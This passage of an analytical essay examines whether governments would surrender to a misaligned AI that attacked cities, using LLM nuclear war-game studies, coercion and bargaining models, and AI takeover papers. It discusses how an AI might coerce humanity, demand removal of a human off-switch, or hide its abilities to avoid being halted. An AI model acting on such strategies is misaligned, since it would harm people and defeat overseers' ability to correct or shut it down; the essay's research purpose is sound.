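The closest thing to a replication of Payne's study is *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Models played two nuclear powers in a border dispute. They could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and at first they also set their own goals. They avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when one side had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

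League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game cause much of the escalation. They cannot say whether the goals or the form of the moves mattered more, because their setup differed from Payne's in both and they ran each version only a few times. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out. The menu of moves is probably not the only cause, because the models also escalated in League and Dawson's third version, which had no menu.

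### What games between models can show

Panda and Reddie, who study nuclear war through games with human players, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that these simulations provide evidence about models and very little about people. They also think the models' aggression reflects the text the models were trained on. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less of it covers how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the AI companies can check it against the training data.

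A model may also behave differently when a decision seems real. Touchent presented the launch as a move in an academic board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. In Payne's games, names such as "State Alpha" and "Premier Beta" gave the models good reason to think nobody would die. How often they threatened cities there is therefore weak evidence of how often they would if they believed the people were real. The games do show that the models can work out such a strategy and argue for it.

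This could matter even if no AI controls a weapon. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that human strategists already get advice from models. Matlin argues in *Position* (2026) that nobody should use such games to inform military plans or policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. For now, Matlin would use open-ended war games only to look for faults in the models.

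The games reveal least about how human governments would respond to an AI that threatened their cities. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that could imitate human decisions in a war game would not capture how strange people are. Payne's models did not come close to imitating how governments decide whether to give in. They never conceded anything, while real governments have sometimes given in to bombing or the threat of it. Japan's leaders in 1945 had a hungry population to fear and an emperor who could overrule them, and the models faced neither pressure.

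## Would humans surrender to an AI that attacked populations?

No AI has attacked a population to make governments surrender, so any answer is an inference from wars between humans and from theoretical models. The record suggests that most governments would resist for as long as they could still fight and had little reason to think surrender would end the killing. This inference becomes less reliable the more the AI's power exceeds that of any past attacker, and a very powerful AI might not need anyone to surrender.

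### When an AI would need people to give in

AI systems run on chips in data centres, and people build the chips, supply the electricity and repair the machines. A misaligned AI that still relied on this work could not get it by brute force alone, because people would have to choose to do it. Coercion is one way to make them comply. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists coercion and widespread destruction among the ways to disempower humanity. It also notes that a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars, which suggests that an AI could not quickly build its own supply chain.

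An AI that could run its own power stations, factories and repairs might still prefer a surrender to a fight, since fighting would take effort and resources. But the greater its advantage, the less it would gain from a surrender. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider the objection that the drawbacks of disempowering humanity might outweigh the benefits for an AI. They reply that a sufficiently superior AI would find it easy, so the drawbacks would be small. If they are right, such an AI would have little reason to bargain with anybody. Pape's definition of coercion excludes changes made too fast for the opponent to resist, and wars of extermination, in which the attacker would accept no concession. A takeover by a self-sufficient AI could be either of these, and the history of bombing is a poor guide to both.

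*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes two ways misaligned AIs might gain control. In the first, they obtain weapons more powerful than any under human control and use them to extort or attack humans. Only the extortion is coercion. In the second, people hand over more and more decisions to AI assistants until the assistants effectively run large companies and other powerful organisations. Nobody surrenders in the second case because nobody receives a demand. According to the paper, many alignment researchers worry more about gradual loss of control than about sudden attack.

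Surrender therefore matters mainly in an intermediate case, where an AI can do terrible harm but still needs something that people can refuse to give. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) offers a way to measure how long that might last. In its model, humans have two sources of leverage over an AI that does not care about them: the share of its output that the AI would lose without their cooperation, and the damage they could do to it if cooperation broke down, as a share of the most it could produce. Unless these add up to more than the share of resources humans need to be as well off as they were before AI, no deal that the AI prefers to a breakdown will leave them that much.

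In a made-up example, humans need 30 per cent of all resources. The AI would lose 20 per cent of its output without them, and they could destroy another 15 per cent. Their leverage is 35 per cent, so a deal that gives them what they need is possible. If robots then cut the AI's dependence on humans to 5 per cent, human leverage falls to 20 per cent and such a deal is no longer possible. Mohseni assumes, without claiming to have proved it, that both sources of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. As a warning, Mohseni cites US horses and mules, whose numbers fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

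### Bargaining with an AI

Most disputes between states end without a war, because war destroys things that both sides could have shared. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2025) starts from this observation and asks whether it would hold between humans and AIs. The argument covers only AIs roughly as powerful as humans, because Goldstein thinks strategic models are no use when one side is vastly more powerful, as people are compared with ants.

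In the bargaining model of war, two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys, say, a fifth of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. If each side has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.4 to each. Any split that gives humans between 0.4 and 0.6, and the AI the rest, is better for both sides than war.

Attacks on cities would add losses only for humans. If humans expected the attacks to reduce the value of fighting by another 0.25, fighting would be worth only 0.15 to them, and they should accept much worse terms. In theory, then, an AI would have some reason to expect better terms from hurting people. But it would be hard to reach a deal and make it last.

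The two sides may disagree about who would win. If humans and the AI each put their own chance of victory at 70 per cent, each values fighting at 0.56 of the pot. Those values add up to more than the whole pot, so no split can satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common. There has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from, and scores on tests of AI ability cannot be converted into odds of victory. People who think of AI as a mere tool might not believe they could lose.

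Mohseni describes a further source of error. If humans would halt a highly capable AI once they recognised its abilities, the AI has a reason to hide them for as long as it can. If it succeeded, its opponents would underestimate it, and it might have to hurt many of them to make its threats believable, as the American army did at Vera Cruz.

Even if both sides agree about the odds, the odds may change. Suppose humans accept half the pot, and the AI's chance of winning a war then rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Fighting is now worth only 0.08 to humans, so the AI can demand nearly everything. If humans foresee this, they may prefer to fight at once, while their chances are still even. Goldstein thinks this problem would be unusually severe because AI abilities keep growing, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AIs may help to improve themselves.

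*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes the situation before any attack as a security dilemma with two stable outcomes, one in which neither side attacks and another in which each attacks because it expects the other to. Once an AI had bombed a city, the peaceful outcome would be gone, and human governments would have to choose between giving in and striking back while they still could. Under the theory, they would have a strong reason to strike back.

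### Adding what happens after surrender

Pape's value of resistance, R, leaves out S, the extra loss that surrender itself may bring. For an attacking AI it helps to split S into two parts: L, the size of the further loss that people fear, and q, the probability that it will follow if they yield. Humans should then resist when

B p(B) − C p(C) > −qL

Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit of resisting (B) is 100 and the chance of securing it, p(B), is 0.3, while the harm from resisting (C) is 60 and its probability, p(C), is 0.9. Resisting is then worth 30 − 54 = −24, so by the original formula humans should surrender. But if surrendering could bring a further loss of 100, they should resist whenever they think the chance of that loss is more than 24 per cent.

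| Situation | R | Yield if the chance of a further loss of 100 is below | Yield if the chance of a further loss of 1,000 is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −24 | 24% | 2.4% |
| Chance of successful resistance falls to 0.05 | −49 | 49% | 4.9% |
| Harm from resisting doubles to 120 | −78 | 78% | 7.8% |
| Harm from resisting rises to 1,000 | −870 | Always yield | 87% |
| Threat becomes doubtful: p(C) falls to 0.4 | 6 | Never yield | Never yield |

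The last column represents a fear of extinction or permanent enslavement. At the starting point, a 3 per cent chance of either after surrender is enough to make resistance the better choice. Doubling the suffering raises that threshold only to 7.8 per cent. An AI that people suspected of wanting them dead would therefore gain little from ordinary punishment, however cruel.

In the fourth row, by contrast, resisting would almost certainly bring a loss as great as the one people fear from surrender. They should then yield even to an AI they deeply distrust, as long as they see at least a 13 per cent chance that it will spare them. Few historical attackers could make such a threat, and the threat is the main reason to doubt that the history of conventional bombing would repeat itself.

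Brutality can also backfire for an AI, as it can for a human attacker whose promises the target doubts. Doubling the harm raises the threshold to 78 per cent for a loss of 100, but people still will not surrender if the cruelty convinces them that the chance of such a loss is 80 per cent.

### Could people believe an AI's promises?

Governments that surrender usually rely on some limit to what the victor will do next. Japan's leaders studied the Byrnes reply for days, looking for such a limit. Great powers have often eased fears about what they would do next by acting in coalitions, bringing other great powers into the negotiations, or exchanging concessions a step at a time. An AI confronting all of humanity could still exchange concessions gradually, but there would be no outside power to guarantee them.

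Some of the AI's likely demands would also remove the only protection people had. Goldstein gives the examples of an AI's freedom to improve itself and a human-controlled off-switch. A compromise on either one changes the balance of power that the compromise depends on. If people gave up the off-switch to stop the attacks, they would be less able to enforce the bargain afterwards.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about an AI that aims above all to preserve itself. Such an AI might make a mutually beneficial deal while it was too weak to take over, but the deal would probably last only until it had the capabilities it needed. That would make q very high. An AI with a different goal, though, might have good reasons to keep its word.

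Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out one such reason. Thompson imagines an AI far more capable than any human, which gives no weight to human welfare and wants a resource that people produce. No government can punish it and nobody can escape it. Each year it can steal everything, or take only part and leave people enough to keep producing. It takes part if

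δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is the gain from stealing everything this year (not the S in Pape's formula), s is the smaller yearly gain once people have stopped producing much, and T is the gain from taking only part each year. The discount factor δ is the value now of one unit received next year, so a more patient AI has a higher δ. If S is 100, s is 5 and T is 30, the AI takes only part when δ is at least about 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

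An AI like this would have a selfish reason to spare people after they surrendered, which lowers q, and the same reason would make it reluctant to kill them beforehand. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor move to a rival AI.

This is a useful answer to the assumption that a misaligned AI must destroy everyone, but it depends on human work remaining valuable. Thompson argues that it would, because even a superintelligence would do better to spend its effort on things only it can do. Mohseni objects that people's work must also be worth more to the AI than the resources they need. The objection seems right to me only if those resources are scarce, but an AI with unlimited ambitions would probably make them scarce.

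Thompson also argues that people could withhold their labour. In a version of the model where the AI has only one chance to take anything, people produce just enough to live on, and a reasonably patient AI pays them in advance to produce more. But the AI in Thompson's model can only trade, steal or leave people alone. It cannot run a punishment campaign, in which it would hurt people until they agreed to work.

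An AI might be able to make binding commitments that governments can't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that this could help solve problems of trust but could also make threats and extortion more effective. Some commitments would be believable only if no human could interfere with them, so people might have to give up control before being able to trust them.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reports Totschnig's argument for surrendering before any attack. On this view, if humans and an AI could each eliminate the other, humanity's best option would be to surrender first, provided that the AI was likely enough to be cooperative. The paper objects that a game in which each side moves only once is too simple a model of the relationship between humans and an AI. Even if the argument holds before an attack, an AI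 that had attacked populations would have given people strong evidence that it was not cooperative.

### How many governments would have to give in?

Japan had one government, and its forces obeyed one emperor. An AI that demanded an end to all resistance would need many governments to comply, including several with nuclear weapons. If ten governments each had an 80 per cent chance of yielding, and decided independently, the chance that all ten would yield would be only about 11 per cent. Real governments would watch one another. If one surrendered, others might conclude that resistance was hopeless, but if the AI carried out a massacre after that surrender, they might decide never to yield.

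The number matters much less if the AI only wants supplies. Mohseni shows that when an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, competition between them drives each group's share down to what it would get if bargaining failed. So an AI that wanted electricity or chips might need only one willing country. Humans would keep their leverage only if the suppliers acted together, or if one of them controlled something the AI could not get elsewhere.

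A divided response could be very violent. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines a large minority of people accepting two AI systems as their new government, which leads to a world war between them and those who refuse. The AIs' supporters win, and the AIs later exterminate the survivors. The scenario is not a forecast, but it points to a gap in the formula, which treats humanity as one decision-maker. A government could rationally surrender to save its own people even if that made everyone else's position worse.

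### Threatening the people an AI needs

An AI that depended on people would harm itself by killing them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) argues that if AIs rely entirely on humans to restore them after failures, the survival of the human population limits how far the AIs can spread. But sufficiently autonomous AIs could keep expanding while humans declined.

Goldstein notes that data centres may stand inside human cities. That would make it hard for humans to attack an AI without killing their own civilians, and hard for the AI to destroy those cities without losing some of its own hardware. Even a city with no data centre may contain the engineers, ports or power companies that a data centre relies on.

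If people understood this, they might doubt that the AI would carry out its threats. In the last row of the table, this doubt lowers the probability of suffering the harm from 0.9 to 0.4. Resistance then has a positive value, and people should hold out even if they trust the AI completely.

An AI that needs people has less reason to kill them whether or not they comply, which makes its threats less credible and its promises to spare them more credible. An independent AI can threaten far more convincingly, but people have less reason to think that it will spare them if they surrender. Coercion would work best for an AI that needed some people and not others, since it could attack those it did not need while offering safety to the rest. The people it spared might still refuse to cooperate, because they might expect it to attack them too once it had replaced them.

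### Where the historical record may mislead

Conventional bombing has usually destroyed cities slowly enough for people to adapt. Germans and Japanese evacuated cities, North Koreans repaired dams and Ukrainians brought in generators. *Targeting National Security* (Shrader 1997), a thesis for a US Air Force school, argues that coercion works when an attacker wears down a nation's security faster than the nation can rebuild it. An AI that could attack without pause might leave no time for repair. Shrader drew the theory from Japan, Vietnam and the American raid on Libya in 1986, so it rests on little more evidence about attacks on this scale than Pape's theory does.

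Speed could also work against the attacker. Japan's leaders took eight days after Hiroshima to accept the Allied terms, and needed that time to meet, argue and make sure their forces would obey. Goldstein warns that AIs may decide so quickly that humans have to rush their own decisions, and rushed decisions produce more errors. A government that lost its communications or its capital in the first hours might be unable to surrender even if it wanted to.

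Targets have often held out hoping that the attacker would tire. NATO's politicians restricted the bombing of Belgrade, and higher fuel prices let Iran put pressure on the United States. An AI would have no voters and perhaps no civilians, so humans could not expect public pressure to make it stop. This lowers p(B), the chance that resistance will succeed. The threat of retaliation against civilians has also sometimes protected cities in wars between states, but humans would have no AI population to threaten. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal that opponents publish "price lists", which in this case might match each human city with a cluster of computers that humans would destroy if the AI attacked that city.

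Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs so that they would find it harder to act together. But humans would also find it harder to surrender to divided AIs, since a promise from one would not bind the others.

Modest demands might succeed where a demand for total surrender would fail. Haun found that weak states resist most when a demand threatens their survival, and an AI might ask only for electricity and a guarantee that nobody would turn it off. If this reduced the benefit of resisting from 100 to 20, R would fall from −24 to −48. People would then yield unless they saw at least a 48 per cent chance of a further loss of 100. But meeting a small demand is not always safe. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union the territory and bases it wanted, partly for fear that more demands would follow. Finland lost even more territory in the resulting war, though it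 kept its independence. An AI's request for more chips would raise the same fear, because the chips could make its next demand harder to refuse.

The most important difference may be military. If an AI could show that it could defeat human defences, it would be using denial, which has the best record of any coercive strategy. But even if p(B) falls to zero, R at the starting values is −54, and people who see a 60 per cent chance of a further loss of 100 should still fight.

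The games between AI models don't help much here, because no human government took part in them. There is also little evidence about threats of near-total destruction, since historians dispute at least two of the four cases Pape counts as nuclear successes.

### What each reading of Japan's surrender would imply

If Japan surrendered because its leaders feared losing more cities to atomic bombs, its surrender is the best precedent for an attacking AI. But the United States left Japan something worth saving and eventually hinted that the imperial house might survive. An AI would also have to give humans something to save by surrendering, and they would have less reason to surrender if it destroyed too much at the start or its intentions seemed murderous.

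The bombs may have worked mainly by making Ketsu-go, Japan's plan to resist an invasion, pointless, since the Americans no longer had to land. An AI might make human armies similarly useless by attacking without exposing any soldiers to them. But an AI that needed people to run its power stations would eventually have to get their cooperation, and they could then do it considerable harm.

In Hasegawa's account, the Soviet attack mattered most because it removed a possible mediator and threatened Japan with a worse conqueror. If a single AI were at war with all of humanity, nobody could mediate, so governments could not delay their decision in the hope of better terms from a third party. They would also have no milder enemy to surrender to. Several rival AIs might change this. In one version of Thompson's model, people can move to a rival that takes less, and the local AI restrains itself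 to keep them.

The Emperor's loss of faith in the beach defences would count as denial. It suggests that an AI might gain more by exposing weaknesses in a government's plans than by killing its citizens. The effect would depend on whether the person who lost faith could also stop the war.

An AI might also force a surrender less directly, by making a government fear revolt. Hungry and frightened people might make a government afraid to continue the war, as they did in Tokyo, even if they never rebelled. But they might also refuse to accept surrender to an AI they believed would exterminate them. Low morale helped Japan's peace faction partly because it made the public less likely to support a coup, and an AI could not count on low morale having that effect.

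Some leaders might use the AI's technology as an excuse to surrender, as Yonai and Suzuki used the atomic bomb. Losing to a machine that no army could match might be less humiliating than losing to a rival state. The excuse would help only leaders who already wanted to surrender, and they would still have to convince people who expected worse to follow if they did.

The evidence from Japan suggests that several pressures combined to end the war. If so, an AI would have to do more than cause suffering to make humans surrender. It would have to convince them that they could not resist successfully and that no outside help would come, but that they could survive if they surrendered. It would also need people with enough authority to make others stop fighting, and nobody has the authority over humanity that Hirohito had over Japan's forces.
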